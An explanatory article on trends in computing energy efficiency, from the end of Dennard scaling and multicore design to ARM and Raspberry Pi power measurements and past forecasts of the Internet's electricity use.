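When transistors shrink by a factor of 1.4 at constant voltage, the energy per switch falls by the same factor, but a chip of the same size has twice as many transistors. At the same clock frequency, the chip's power rises 1.4-fold. If the clock also speeds up 1.4-fold, as it would under Dennard's rules, power doubles. The Pentium 4 already used 103 watts, close to what an ordinary fan and heat sink could remove from a desktop chip.

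Intel canceled the planned successor to the Pentium 4 in May 2004 and dropped a promised 4 GHz Pentium 4 that October. In 2005 it began selling desktop chips with two cores, each a complete processor that can run its own program. The fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 GHz, about 240 times the clock frequency of the first 386 in 1985. In 2024, Intel's fastest desktop chip reached 6.2 GHz in short bursts, only 1.6 times the frequency of that Pentium 4.

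A fixed power limit also restricts how much of a chip can work at once. If the voltage and clock frequency stay constant, the share of transistors that can be active falls 1.4-fold with each generation. Starting from 100 percent, it drops to about half after two generations and 13 percent after six. Engineers call the unused part dark silicon. In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (2011), Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues projected that 21 percent of a chip would have to be off at the 22-nanometer generation and more than half at 8 nanometers. Designers have mostly avoided leaving large areas completely unused by filling the space with memory, which switches rarely, running some circuits at lower frequencies, and adding specialized circuits that work at different times.

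Switches per joule would rise about 5.4-fold in a decade at constant voltage with a new generation every two years. The doubling time of 2.6 years that Koomey found after 2000 implies about a 14-fold rise. The remaining factor of 2.7 came from the small voltage reductions that were still possible and from better chip and system design.

### More cores at lower speed

A slower core can run at a lower voltage, so it uses less energy per operation. Power depends on *V*² × *f*, and in the simplest case voltage falls in proportion to frequency, so power falls with the cube of the frequency. A core at 80 percent speed then uses 51 percent of the power. Two such cores complete 1.6 times as much work as one core at full speed, on nearly the same power.

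Grochowski and Annavaram's exponent of 1.75 for Intel's processors gives a more cautious estimate. With that exponent, a core designed for half the speed uses about 30 percent of the power, so two of them do the same work as the original on 40 percent less power. Pollack's rule, named after an Intel engineer, explains much of this advantage. Design improvements raise a core's performance only with the square root of its complexity, while its power rises roughly in proportion to that complexity. Four cores a quarter the size of a large one would each be half as fast, and together they would do twice the work.

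These gains require work that can be divided among cores. If a tenth of a program has to run on a single core, four cores speed it up only 3.1-fold, and no number of cores can speed it up more than tenfold. Voltage also cannot fall much further once it is close to the threshold voltage. In Electronic Design, Koomey and Naffziger conclude that multiple cores could not maintain the historical rates of improvement in either performance or efficiency.

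Supercomputer programs divide well among many cores, and LineShine, in Shenzhen, takes this approach very far. It leads the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the fastest supercomputers, and uses ordinary processors without separate accelerators. Each processor has 304 cores running at only 1.55 GHz, less than half the speed of the last Pentium 4 chips (Cozma 2026, *TOP500 at ISC'26*). It can in theory perform 60.3 trillion FLOP per second on 690 watts, or 87 billion FLOP per joule. That is 128 FLOP per core in every clock cycle, which is possible only because the cores have wide circuits for vector and matrix arithmetic.

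The complete machine achieves 52 billion FLOP per joule, based on the performance and power reported in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). It reaches 80 percent of its theoretical speed on the benchmark and draws about 35 percent more power than the rated total of its 45,360 processors. These two losses account for the difference in efficiency between the chip and the machine.

### New transistor shapes

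In a conventional transistor, the gate lies flat on top of the channel that carries the current, so it has little control over current that flows deeper in the silicon. In a FinFET, the channel is a thin upright fin and the gate covers three of its sides. The gate therefore has more control over the current, which brings *n* closer to 1. Designers can then reduce leakage, or keep leakage the same and lower the threshold and supply voltages.

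Intel introduced FinFETs in its 22-nanometer processors in 2012. It said they used less than half the power of its flat 32-nanometer transistors at the same speed. Shrinking alone would have cut the energy per switch by a factor of about 1.4. The new shape, and the lower voltage it allowed, contributed at least another factor of 1.4, a substantial gain but well short of what Dennard scaling provided in each generation. Newer designs surround the channel with the gate on all sides, but they still cannot bring *n* below 1.

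### Switching off idle circuits

Stopping the clock signal to an idle circuit ends its switching but not its leakage. As leakage grew, designers added power gating, which disconnects whole blocks of a chip from the power supply. Restarting a block takes time and energy, so chips have several sleep states, and the deeper ones use less power but take longer to leave. A small controller chooses the state. In one AMD laptop chip that Koomey and Naffziger describe, this controller took up 0.05 percent of the chip's computing capability.

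AMD's laptops show how much these techniques can save. Their typical-use efficiency doubled about every 1.7 years from 2008 to 2016, according to Electronic Design, a 26-fold gain in eight years. At the rate for peak-output efficiency, which doubled every 2.6 years, the gain would have been about eightfold.

The 26-fold figure depends on Koomey and Naffziger's assumption that the amount of computing a laptop does rises in line with its maximum speed. If its owner writes the same letters on a faster machine, the index still counts the extra speed as extra computation. The fall in electricity use is real, but laptops may not have done some of the computation the index counts. AMD, Naffziger's employer, supplied the laptop data.

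Servers had a different problem, since they are seldom completely idle. In *The Case for Energy-Proportional Computing* (2007), Luiz Barroso and Urs Hölzle of Google examined more than 5,000 of the company's servers over six months and found that most of the time they ran at 10 to 50 percent of full load. Even an efficient server used about half its full power when idle. At 30 percent load it would use about 65 percent of full power, so it was less than half as efficient as at full load.

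Barroso and Hölzle urged engineers to make power use proportional to workload. A server that needs only 10 percent of its full power when idle uses 37 percent at 30 percent load, over two fifths less than a server that idles at half power. Processors already adjusted their power to the load fairly well, but memory, disks and network equipment did not. Disks used much of their power just to keep spinning.

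Later benchmark results suggest that manufacturers made considerable progress in reducing servers' power at low load relative to full power. Servers' typical-use efficiency, which Koomey and Naffziger base on power at 10 percent load, rose about 3.3 times as much as peak-output efficiency between 2009 and 2016. Power at 10 percent load must therefore have fallen by the same factor as a share of full power. If that share was 60 percent in 2009, for example, it was about 18 percent in 2016. Manufacturers choose and tune the servers they submit, so the average server in use probably improved less.

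Savings of this kind run out as idle power approaches zero. A computer that uses 100 watts at full load for 2 percent of the time and half a watt otherwise averages 2.5 watts, and full-load operation accounts for 80 percent of that. Any large further gain has to come from peak-output efficiency. Koomey and Naffziger expected laptops to reach this point during the 2020s.

### Specialized circuits

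A general-purpose processor uses very little of its energy for arithmetic. Mark Horowitz's *Computing's Energy Problem* (2014) gives approximate energy figures, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule), for chips with 45-nanometer features running at 0.9 volts.

| Step | Energy |
|---|---|
| Add two 32-bit whole numbers | 0.1 pJ |
| Multiply two 32-bit fractional numbers | about 4 pJ |
| Read 64 bits from a small on-chip memory | 10 pJ |
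| Carry out a complete "add" instruction | about 70 pJ |
| Read 64 bits from main memory | 1,300–2,600 pJ |

The addition accounts for about one part in 700 of the instruction's energy. The processor uses the rest to fetch the instruction, decode it, move the numbers and control the steps. If the numbers come from main memory, fetching them takes more than ten thousand times as much energy as adding them. A circuit built for one task can avoid most of this overhead because it needs few or no instructions, performs many operations on each piece of data and keeps intermediate results close by.

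Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues (2010), in *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips*, worked out where the savings come from in high-definition video compression. Their starting point, a simulated four-core processor, used 500 times as much energy as a chip built only for that task. Broadly useful changes, such as instructions that perform the same operation on many numbers at once, reduced the energy sevenfold, but more than 90 percent of what remained was overhead. They then added units designed for each stage of video compression, which performed hundreds of operations per instruction and cut energy use by another factor of 25. The final design used about three times as much energy as the dedicated chip (500 / (7 × 25) ≈ 2.9).

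The factor of 500 is far larger than the gain from any other replacement, but it applies to only one task. A video circuit cannot run a spreadsheet, and only a large market can repay the cost of designing one. The gain is also largely one-time, because once the overhead is gone, further progress again depends on better transistors or less arithmetic. Graphics processors (GPUs) are a compromise, since a single instruction controls many arithmetic units but programmers can still use them for many tasks. They later became the main accelerators for AI. In June 2026, 276 of the 500 machines in the TOP500 had accelerators.

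### Measuring the slower trend

AMD's data for 2008 to 2016 lay almost exactly on the 2.6-year trend that Koomey had found for the years after 2000, which makes it less likely that the slowdown was an accident of his original sample.

Researchers disagree about when the slowdown began. Koomey writes that Dennard scaling ended in "2000 or so", while many histories give a date of about 2005, when clock speeds stalled. Studies of supercomputers give later dates. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* cites one that found that performance growth slowed from 2008, and its own data show a break in 2013.

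Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Before 2004, voltage was already falling too slowly to keep pace with shrinking features. As the Pentium 4's features halved in size from 0.18 to 0.09 micrometers, its voltage fell by only 16 percent. Clock speeds continued to rise until heat prevented further increases. Supercomputer builders could make up for slower progress in each chip by buying more chips.

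Koomey's data do not establish when the slowdown began. The median computer in his sample became 7.5 times as efficient between 2001 and 2009. At the old pace, efficiency would have risen 5.9-fold by 2005, leaving only a 1.3-fold gain for the next four years, so an earlier break seems more likely. However, if the scores for 2001 are 2.2 times too high, as those of some early Pentium 4 machines may be, the gain over the eight years was 16.5-fold, which would fit the old pace until 2005 followed by a doubling every 2.7 years.

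Supercomputers provide a much larger sample. In *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency*, Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024) found that supercomputers' energy efficiency doubled every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023, while their performance doubled every 1.85 years. The University of Granada's *UGR researchers conclude that the energy efficiency of supercomputers doubles* (2024) reports that the study covered 9,682 entries from thirty TOP500 lists. Thirty lists have 15,000 places, so about a third of the entries are missing, presumably because many operators did not publish their power use.

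| Machines | Period | Measure | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koomey's computers | after 2000 | peak output | 2.6 years |
| AMD laptops | 2008–2016 | typical use | 1.7 years |
| Servers | 2009–2016 | peak output | 2.9 years |
| Servers | 2009–2016 | typical use | 1.7 years |
| Supercomputers | 2008–2023 | peak output | 2.29 years |

Supercomputer performance grew 45.5 percent a year and efficiency 35.4 percent, so power use grew about 7.5 percent a year (1.455 / 1.354 ≈ 1.075). Over fifteen years, performance rose about 276-fold, efficiency 94-fold and power use 2.9-fold. At Koomey's original pace, efficiency would have risen about 750-fold, and the same performance would have needed roughly a third of the power used in 2008.

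This calculation assumes that both trends describe the same machines. Growth also varied from year to year. The average electricity use of TOP500 machines was almost constant from 2014 until 2018, then rose until 2023, according to *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC*. In supercomputing as a whole, though, computation grew faster than efficiency.

### The Green500 since 2013

The Green500 ranks the machines in the TOP500 by FLOP per joule on Linpack, a benchmark that solves a large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The best result rose from 4.5 billion FLOP per joule in late 2013 to 65.4 billion in 2023, doubling about every 2.6 years. GPUs contributed much of the increase, especially after 2019.

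Progress then almost stopped. The German system JEDI led in November 2024 with 72.7 billion (TOP500, 2024). Günsch reports in *Green500* that the current leader, KAIROS in Toulouse, entered the list in November 2025 with 73.28 billion and was still first on November 16, 2026, when the top ten had not changed. The record therefore rose by less than 1 percent in two years. At the rate Prieto and colleagues measured, it would have reached about 133 billion.

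The standstill probably reflects which machines enter the list more than a sudden failure of chip technology. Only 27 new systems joined in November 2026, the fewest ever (TOP500, 2026). *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links the shortage to AI data centers, which are taking up the new hardware. The four most efficient systems all use Nvidia's GH200 chip. Helios, an existing machine in Poland, almost tripled its performance by adding processor cores, but its efficiency did not improve.

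The benchmark also misses much of the progress in AI chips, which mostly compute with lower-precision numbers. TOP500 lists a second test that allows lower precision for most of the work and then corrects the result to 64-bit accuracy. On that test, Europe's fastest machine, which uses Nvidia's GH200 chips, ran 7.9 times as fast as on Linpack, and a Japanese system with the newer B200 ran 24.4 times as fast. The Green500 is therefore good evidence of a standstill in 64-bit computing but weak evidence about AI hardware.

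The leader also does not represent the machines that use the most electricity. KAIROS draws 46 kilowatts, while LineShine draws 42,220. Small systems have an advantage because efficiency tends to fall slightly as machines of the same design get larger. Nine of the ten fastest computers in June 2026 have published power figures. Together, those nine achieved about 45 billion FLOP per joule, less than two thirds of the record. Operators report their own results, with almost no independent checks.

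Linpack keeps a machine's arithmetic circuits busy, which few real programs do. Another benchmark, HPCG, depends much more on fetching data from memory. The next table compares LineShine with Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer from 2020 that also has no separate accelerators.

| | Fugaku (2020) | LineShine (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 29.9 MW | 42.2 MW |
| Linpack, billion FLOP per joule | 14.8 | 52.1 |
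| HPCG, billion FLOP per joule | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Efficiency rose 3.5-fold in six years on Linpack but did not rise on HPCG. The HPCG figures are approximate because they use each machine's power during Linpack, but the error is unlikely to be large enough to hide a 3.5-fold gain. As Horowitz's figures suggest, reducing the energy used for arithmetic saves little in a program that mostly moves data.

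## Low-power processors and the single-board computer

A single-board computer is a complete computer on one small circuit board. MOS Technology's KIM-1 of 1976 had a 6502 processor, about a kilobyte of memory, a keypad and a six-digit display. It cost $245 and used a few watts. The first Raspberry Pi, which went on sale in 2012 for $35, also used a few watts. The KIM-1 could run only short programs that its owner typed in as numbers, while the Raspberry Pi ran a full operating system and a web browser. Small, low-power boards therefore predate most of the gains in efficiency, which greatly increased what such a board could do.

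### Acorn's ARM processor

Most single-board computers now use ARM processors, whose designers started out with hobby kits like the KIM-1. In Speleotrove's *The Acorn 6502 Microcomputer Kit*, the engineer Steve Furber recalls building the first prototype of the MK14, a British kit, by hand. Sophie Wilson looked at it, said she could do better and designed the System 1, which Acorn Computers sold. Acorn then won a contract to build a home computer for the BBC. It expected to sell 12,000 but sold about 1.5 million.

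By 1983, Acorn needed a faster processor. Wilson and Furber tested the available 16-bit chips and found that none could read data as fast as memory could now supply it, according to The Register's *ARM creators Sophie Wilson and Steve Furber* (2012). They decided to design their own processor, with a small set of simple instructions.

Acorn's engineers designed the first ARM processor for a cheap desktop computer and had no plans for portable devices. To keep the cost down, the chip had to go in a plastic package, which could shed only about a watt of heat. Steve Furber, one of the designers, explains in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Steve Furber* (2012) that their design software predicted power only roughly, so they left a very large safety margin. The finished chip used less than a tenth of a watt. When Furber tested it on April 26, 1985, his meter showed no current. A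 fault had cut off the chip's power supply, and the chip was running on small currents that leaked in from the circuits around it.

Intel's 386, released the same year, used nearly 2 watts. It had 275,000 transistors, compared with the ARM's 25,000, as *Reverse engineering the ARM1, ancestor of the iPhone's processor* (2015) reports. Intel's manufacturing process produced features half the size, so each of its transistors should have needed less energy per switch. Acorn's chip used less power because it had far fewer transistors and ran at about half the clock frequency.

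In 1990 Acorn, Apple and the chipmaker VLSI Technology set up ARM as a separate company, because Apple wanted Acorn's processor for its Newton handheld computer. ARM licensed its designs to other companies instead of making chips. Its first chief executive told Archives of IT that ARM promised in its first brochure the most instructions per second both per watt and per dollar.

### Systems on a chip

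Acorn's Archimedes computer of 1987 needed four main chips: the processor, a memory controller, a video controller, and an input/output controller. The ARM processor was so small that designers could later combine all four on one chip. Furber said in Redgate's *Steve Furber* that this became feasible only in the 1990s, when a chip could hold enough transistors for everything except the memory.

A system on a chip saves energy because signals travel shorter distances. A signal between two chips must charge a pin, a track on the circuit board and the input of the second chip, which together have far more capacitance than a short wire inside a chip. By Horowitz's figures, reading from main memory takes at least 130 times as much energy as reading from a small memory on the processor's own chip. Integration can also make a computer faster. When Acorn added a small memory to its third ARM processor,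 real machines became five times as fast, although the clock frequency was only 2.5 times as high.

Systems on a chip suited mobile phones, which had little room and small batteries. ARM processors are in more than 95 percent of the world's smartphones, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Chip Hall of Fame*. Furber put total shipments of ARM processors at over 30 billion in early 2012. ARM's customers shipped more than 10 billion chips in the quarter to September 2026, according to 凤凰网's report on the company's results, *Arm第二财季营收14.43亿美元增27%，GAAP净利润1.30亿美元降45%* (2026).

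The first Raspberry Pi used Broadcom's BCM2835, a chip that combined one ARM core with a graphics processor from the company's line of multimedia chips for phones.

### Why the boards were small and why they were cheap

Energy-efficient processors allowed single-board computers to be small. The first Raspberry Pi used about 3 watts at full load, so it could run on a typical 2012 phone charger, which supplied about 5 watts. A bare board can shed 3 watts of heat without a fan. A desktop computer with a 103-watt Pentium 4 needed a large heat sink, a fan and a heavy power supply, no matter how few circuit boards it had.

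The single-board computer could sell for $35 because of mass production and chip integration, not energy efficiency. A system on a chip is expensive to design but cheap to produce in large numbers, and phones and other consumer devices sold in large enough numbers to spread the design cost. Combining several chips into one also saved packages, board space and assembly.

The price of the Raspberry Pi 5 has since risen with no change in its efficiency. *A Raspberry Pi Just Got 26% Pricier. You Should Be Worried* (Barr, 2026) reports that the version with 16 gigabytes of memory cost $120 when it went on sale in January 2025 and $385 in November 2026. The increase came from a shortage of memory, which is still on a separate chip. *Why the Raspberry Pi 5 now costs three times its launch price* (James, 2026) attributes the shortage to demand from AI. According to Raspberry Pi (2026), about a third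 of the boards and modules it sells contain either no separate memory chip or an older type that the shortage has not affected.

### Raspberry Pi models compared

The most useful measurements come from *green machines*, a University of Maine table for which Vince Weaver ran the Linpack benchmark on many small computers and measured their power use. The next table gives his results for the main Raspberry Pi models and two smaller "Zero" boards. The full-load figure is the average power during the test, and a GFLOP is a billion FLOP.

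| Model | Year | Idle power | Full-load power | Highest power | GFLOP/s | GFLOP/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 2012 | 2.7 W | 2.9 W | 3.0 W | 0.213 | 0.073 |
| Model B+ | 2014 | 1.6 W | 1.8 W | 1.9 W | 0.213 | 0.118 |
| Pi 2 | 2015 | 1.8 W | 3.4 W | 3.6 W | 1.47 | 0.432 |
| Pi 3 | 2016 | 1.8 W | 4.3 W | 4.8 W | 3.62 | 0.813 |
| Zero W | 2017 | 0.6 W | 1.0 W | 1.1 W | 0.247 | 0.238 |
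| Pi 3B+ | 2018 | 2.6 W | 7.3 W | 9.4 W | 5.3 | 0.73 |
| Pi 4 (64-bit software) | 2019 | 2.6 W | 6.7 W | 7.3 W | 13.5 | 2.02 |
| Zero 2 W | 2021 | 0.9 W | 3.5 W | 4.8 W | 5.10 | 1.46 |
| Pi 5 | 2023 | 4.3 W | 8.6 W | 15.2 W | 31.4 | 3.6 |

Between the Model B and the Pi 5, speed rose 147-fold and efficiency 49-fold, so full-load power tripled. Raspberry Pi could have used more of the efficiency gain to limit power, as it did with the Zero 2 W, which is 24 times as fast as the Model B and uses only about 20 percent more power. It evidently judged that buyers of its main boards wanted speed. The Pi 5 can briefly draw three times the output of an old 5-watt phone charger, and the company sells a 27-watt power supply and a fan for it.

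Efficiency doubled about every 2.1 years over the whole period, but much of the early gain came from spreading idle power over more work rather than from more efficient processors. Faster processors had made whole PCs more efficient in much the same way in the 1980s. The Model B+ used 1.6 watts when idle and 1.8 at full load, so almost all its electricity went into keeping the board on. The Pi 2 had four newer cores and did seven times as much arithmetic on less than twice the power, but above idle, both boards used roughly one watt per GFLOP/s. From the Pi 2 to the Pi 5, efficiency doubled every 2.8 years, close to the 2.6 years that Koomey found for computers after 2000.

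Software and cooling also affect the results. With 32-bit software, the same Pi 4 reached 1.35 GFLOP/s per watt, a third less than with 64-bit software. The Pi 3 can overheat on Linpack without extra cooling, according to *A Raspberry Pi Cluster Instrumented for Fine-Grained Power Measurement*, so the small fall in efficiency from the Pi 3 to the Pi 3B+ may partly reflect test conditions. The tests also don't use the graphics processor, which on the early boards could in theory do more than ten times as much arithmetic as the processor cores.

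The Pi 5 is still the newest main model, and the company is designing a Raspberry Pi 6. *Raspberry Pi Zero 3 W and Pi 4 Model A* (Bret, 2026) reports that software files from October 2026 point to a Zero 3 W with the Pi 4's chip, but the company has not announced one.

A desktop computer can be more efficient than a small board. Geerling (2024), in *M4 Mac mini's efficiency is incredible*, measured 6.74 GFLOP/s per watt on the Mac mini, which has a newer chip than the Pi 5 and is almost twice as efficient. The Mac was also nine times as fast and drew only 3 to 4 watts when idle. The Pi 5 uses less power at full load because it does much less work.

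### Comparisons with older computers

The Cray-1, a 1976 supercomputer, is often used for comparison. Its peak speed is usually given as 160 million FLOP per second and its power draw as about 115 kilowatts, or 1,400 FLOP per joule. The first Raspberry Pi achieved 213 million FLOP per second on 2.9 watts, or 73 million FLOP per joule, making it a little faster than the Cray-1 and about 53,000 times as efficient. The Pi 5 is about 2.6 million times as efficient as the Cray-1.

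These ratios compare the Cray's theoretical maximum with the Pi's measured speed, and they leave out the electricity for the Cray's cooling and disks. Both choices favor the Cray, so the true ratios are larger. The comparison also covers only arithmetic on fractional numbers, for which Cray had specialized its machine. That may be why the 53,000-fold gain over 36 years works out to one doubling every 2.3 years, a much slower rate than Koomey's law. The comparison is a poor guide to ordinary programs, which made little use of the Cray's arithmetic circuits.

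Weaver's table allows a fairer comparison, because he ran the same benchmark on a PC with a Pentium II, a processor of the late 1990s. The PC reached 0.238 GFLOP/s on 48.3 watts, and the Raspberry Pi Zero W reached 0.247 GFLOP/s on 1.0 watt. The Pi was slightly faster and used about a fiftieth of the power. Weaver also tested an Apple IIe, a home computer with a later version of the KIM-1's processor. It reached 133 FLOP/s on 20 watts, though he wrote that test in BASIC, which slowed the machine considerably.

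### Do small boards replace larger computers?

Raspberry Pi sold 7.6 million boards and modules in 2025 and has sold more than 75 million in all. It sold another 4.2 million in the first half of 2026, 17 percent more than a year earlier, despite higher prices (Koopman, 2026, *Raspberry Pi shares surge as profit triples on hot demand*).

Raspberry Pi tells investors that about three quarters of the boards and modules it sold in 2025 went to industrial customers, and the rest to enthusiasts and schools. The company lists uses such as digital signs, factory automation, medical equipment, vehicle chargers and thin clients, which are simple terminals that rely on a server for most of their work. A thin client often replaces a desktop PC, while a board in a vehicle charger probably replaces a simpler controller or adds a computer where there was none. The sales figures do not show how many boards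 replace PCs, replace simpler controllers or add new computers.

The company also states that its computers use at least 85 percent less power than "legacy desktop PCs". Weaver's measurements roughly support this. A desktop with a 2013 Intel processor averaged 92.7 watts at full load and 22.3 when idle, so the Pi 5 uses 91 percent less at full load and 81 percent less when idle. However, the desktop was more than four times as fast.

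A board saves electricity only if it replaces something that uses more. Suppose every board is a Pi 5 that idles day and night. Replacing a desktop of this kind that also idles constantly saves 18 watts, enough to run four more boards in new uses. Total electricity use therefore falls only if more than about one board in five replaces a desktop. The amounts are small either way. If all 75 million boards ran continuously at 4 watts, they would draw 300 megawatts, about seven times as much as the LineShine supercomputer.

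Small boards are poor substitutes for large computers in heavy calculations. Weaver connected 24 Pi 2 boards into a cluster, which reached 15.5 GFLOP/s on 93 watts. The 2013 desktop reached 145 GFLOP/s on the same power. The cluster also reached less than half the combined speed of 24 boards working separately, because its boards had to exchange data over a network.

### Batteries and solar power

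In 2011, Koomey told MIT Technology Review that the battery needed for a fixed amount of computing halves every year and a half. Over ten years, the battery would shrink to a hundredth of its size at that rate, or to a fourteenth at the slower pace since 2000.

Koomey and colleagues gave the example of the BigBelly, a public trash can with a small solar panel. It compresses trash to a fifth of its volume and sends a text message when it is full, so collectors make fewer trips. The motor probably uses far more energy than the electronics, but the electronics need to be efficient because they have to monitor the can day and night without draining its battery.

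For devices that are idle most of the time, such as a sensor that takes one reading an hour, idle power matters more than efficiency at full load. An idle Zero W uses 14.4 watt-hours a day. With the equivalent of three hours of full sun a day, it needs a solar panel of about 5 watts, ignoring battery losses. An idle Pi 5 uses 103 watt-hours a day and needs a panel of about 34 watts, so it is the worse choice for such a sensor even though it is 15 times as efficient at full load.

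Most small sensors instead use a microcontroller, a chip with a simple processor and its own small memory, which can sleep between readings. If a sensor draws 50 milliwatts for one second every minute and 0.01 milliwatts while asleep, it averages 0.84 milliwatts. Two AA batteries holding 6 watt-hours could run it for about 300 days, and a solar cell smaller than a fingernail could power it in full sun. More efficient processors reduce the energy used for computing, but not the energy the radio needs to send each reading.

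Raspberry Pi sold 8.4 million microcontrollers in 2025, the first year they outsold its boards and modules. Higher memory prices may widen the gap, since hobbyists are already moving to microcontrollers for small projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *16GB Raspberry Pi 5 hiked to $385*.

### Small AI models on low-power boards

Single-board computers can now run small language models. To produce each token, the computer typically has to read from memory nearly all the model's parameters, which are the numbers set during training. A model with a billion 4-bit parameters takes up half a gigabyte. The Pi 5's memory can deliver at most about 17 gigabytes per second, which limits such a model to roughly 34 tokens per second. If the board drew 8.6 watts, as it did on Linpack, each token would take at least 0.25 joules, and a 300-token answer at least 0.02 watt-hours.

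That is less than a tenth of the 0.24 watt-hours that Google reported for a median Gemini prompt, but a model this small gives much weaker answers. The estimate assumes that the Pi's memory runs at full speed, and it leaves out idle time, which Google's figure includes.

In early 2026, Raspberry Pi launched the AI HAT+ 2, an add-on board with an AI accelerator that can run language models and models that interpret images. The company promotes AI on its boards as faster to respond, more private and cheaper than AI in a data center. A camera that analyzes its own pictures, for instance, does not have to send them over a network. Whether running AI on a Pi also saves electricity depends on how often people use it, because an idle Pi 5 uses about 100 watt-hours a day.

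## Electricity used by computers and data centers up to 2018

The full-load power of a typical PC stayed about constant for decades, so electricity use tended to rise as PCs spread. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, estimated that office equipment in commercial buildings used 58 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 58 billion kilowatt-hours, in 1990, about 7 percent of those buildings' electricity. The laboratory expected this equipment's use to reach 78 TWh by 2010 without programs such as Energy Star, a government label for equipment with power-saving features.

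### The 1999 forecast by Huber and Mills

In May 1999, Forbes magazine published a far more dramatic forecast by Peter Huber and Mark Mills. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reproduces it in full. Huber and Mills accepted that chips were becoming more efficient but argued that demand for computing was rising much faster. They estimated that the Internet's equipment used 290 TWh a year, or 8 percent of US electricity, and that all computers and chips, including their manufacture, used 13 percent. They thought it reasonable to expect half of the US grid to power the digital economy within a decade. Mills had made the estimates in a report for the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of the Western Fuels Association, a coal supplier.

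Much of the forecast depended on how much power a PC used. Huber and Mills put it at 1,000 watts, including accessories, and calculated that someone online for 12 hours a week would use about 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year. However, 1,000 watts for 12 hours a week comes to 624 kilowatt-hours a year. In a letter to Forbes, researchers from the Berkeley laboratory, the US Environmental Protection Agency and an industry association replied that a PC and monitor used about 150 watts. An office PC, monitor and printer averaged 60 watts over the year, including the time they were in sleep mode or switched off.

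Amory Lovins, an energy analyst who had long promoted efficiency, also wrote to Forbes. He agreed that usage and efficiency were in a race but thought efficiency was becoming more likely to win.

### How the Berkeley laboratory tested the forecast

In *Initial comments on "The Internet Begins with Coal"* (1999), Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues checked each of Mills's assumptions and replaced those that conflicted with measurements. The table shows the five largest items in Mills's total for equipment in use, in TWh per year.

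| Equipment | Mills | Berkeley | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes of large web companies | 72 | 5.5 | 19 kilowatts each with cooling, not 250 |
| Servers for other websites | 52 | 2.1 | Several sites share a server, which draws 300 watts, not 1,500 |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | Calculated from minutes of calls |
| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 | 200 watts, not 1,000, and fewer hours online |
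| Home PCs | 31 | 5 | The same two corrections |

Mills had assumed that every mainframe drew as much power as a supercomputer with about 520 processors, and that each website had its own server. Together, corrections to his estimate reduced the total about eightfold, to roughly 1 percent of US electricity use.

Some of the Berkeley team's replacements were guesses too. The team had no data on how many sites shared a server and assumed five. It also had no good way to decide how much of an office PC's use to attribute to the Internet. It called its results preliminary and recommended counting all office equipment instead, because the total number of PCs was much better known than the number used for the Internet.

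Kawamoto, Koomey and colleagues (2001), in *Electricity Used by Office Equipment and Network Equipment in the U.S.*, estimated this equipment's electricity use as of the end of 1999. For each type of equipment, they estimated the number of machines from sales and typical lifetimes, then multiplied it by the power used and hours spent in active, low-power and off modes. A desktop computer without its monitor used 213 kilowatt-hours a year in an office and 49 at home. Office and network equipment together used 74 TWh a year, about 2 percent of US electricity. Including telecommunications and electronics manufacturing raised the share to 3 percent, compared with the 13 percent that Huber and Mills had claimed.

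Other evidence supported the same conclusion. Roth, Goldstein and Kleinman, in *Energy Consumption by Commercial Office and Telecommunication Equipment*, describe a separate count by the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, which put commercial equipment at 2.7 percent of US electricity in 2000. Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, noted that US electricity sales had grown 2.6 percent a year from 1985 to 1995 but only 2.1 percent a year since then, while Internet use grew rapidly. The sales figures are weaker evidence, because slower growth in other uses of electricity could have hidden growth in computing.

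Mills answered that his model agreed reasonably well with a government survey, which he said had put computers in commercial buildings at 4 percent of US electricity in 1995. Even if that figure was right, the share would have had to triple in about three years to reach 13 percent. In a later article on the Manhattan Institute's website, Huber and Mills maintained that research since then had confirmed their conclusions. The two detailed counts contradict those conclusions, and their forecast for the following decade was far too high. In 2010 data centers used about 2 percent of US electricity, and the PCs and networks connected to them could not have used enough to bring the total to the predicted half.

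The laboratory's figures suggest that electricity used by commercial office equipment barely grew in the 1990s, although annual computer shipments increased fivefold over about the same period. More than 70 percent of the 74 TWh in 1999 went to such equipment, so it used at least 52 TWh, compared with an estimated 58 TWh in 1990. The two studies may define office equipment differently, so the small apparent fall means little. Power-saving modes helped limit electricity use. Kawamoto and colleagues estimated that they saved 23 TWh a year, even though many machines had them switched off or set up wrongly. Large computers also became more efficient. The average mainframe's power draw fell from about 25 kilowatts in the late 1980s to 10 in 1999, partly because manufacturers switched to CMOS.

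### Data centers from 2000 to 2010

Growth in electricity use then shifted from desktop computers to data centers. In *Worldwide electricity used in data centers*, Koomey (2008) estimated that data centers worldwide used 70.8 TWh in 2000 and 152.5 TWh in 2005, an increase of 16.7 percent a year. He multiplied the number of servers, taken from the market research firm IDC, by the typical power use of popular models, then added the electricity used by storage, internal networks and cooling.

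The number of servers rose from 14.1 million to 27.3 million, while their average power rose only from 236 to 257 watts. Electricity used by servers therefore grew 2.1-fold (1.93 × 1.09), mostly because companies bought more of the cheapest type. If servers' efficiency doubled every 2.6 years, as Koomey found for computers after 2000, it rose 3.8-fold in those five years. The servers' combined computing capacity would then have grown about eightfold. Efficiency gains thus greatly reduced the electricity used per computation, but demand for computation in data centers grew faster than efficiency.

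The estimate for cooling was less certain. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. Koomey assumed a PUE of 2.0 in both years, so every kilowatt-hour for computing required another for cooling and power distribution. He knew of only two studies that documented PUE values, which ranged from 1.2 to more than 4.0. An error in the average would change the totals substantially but would hardly affect the growth rate, as long as PUE stayed about the same.

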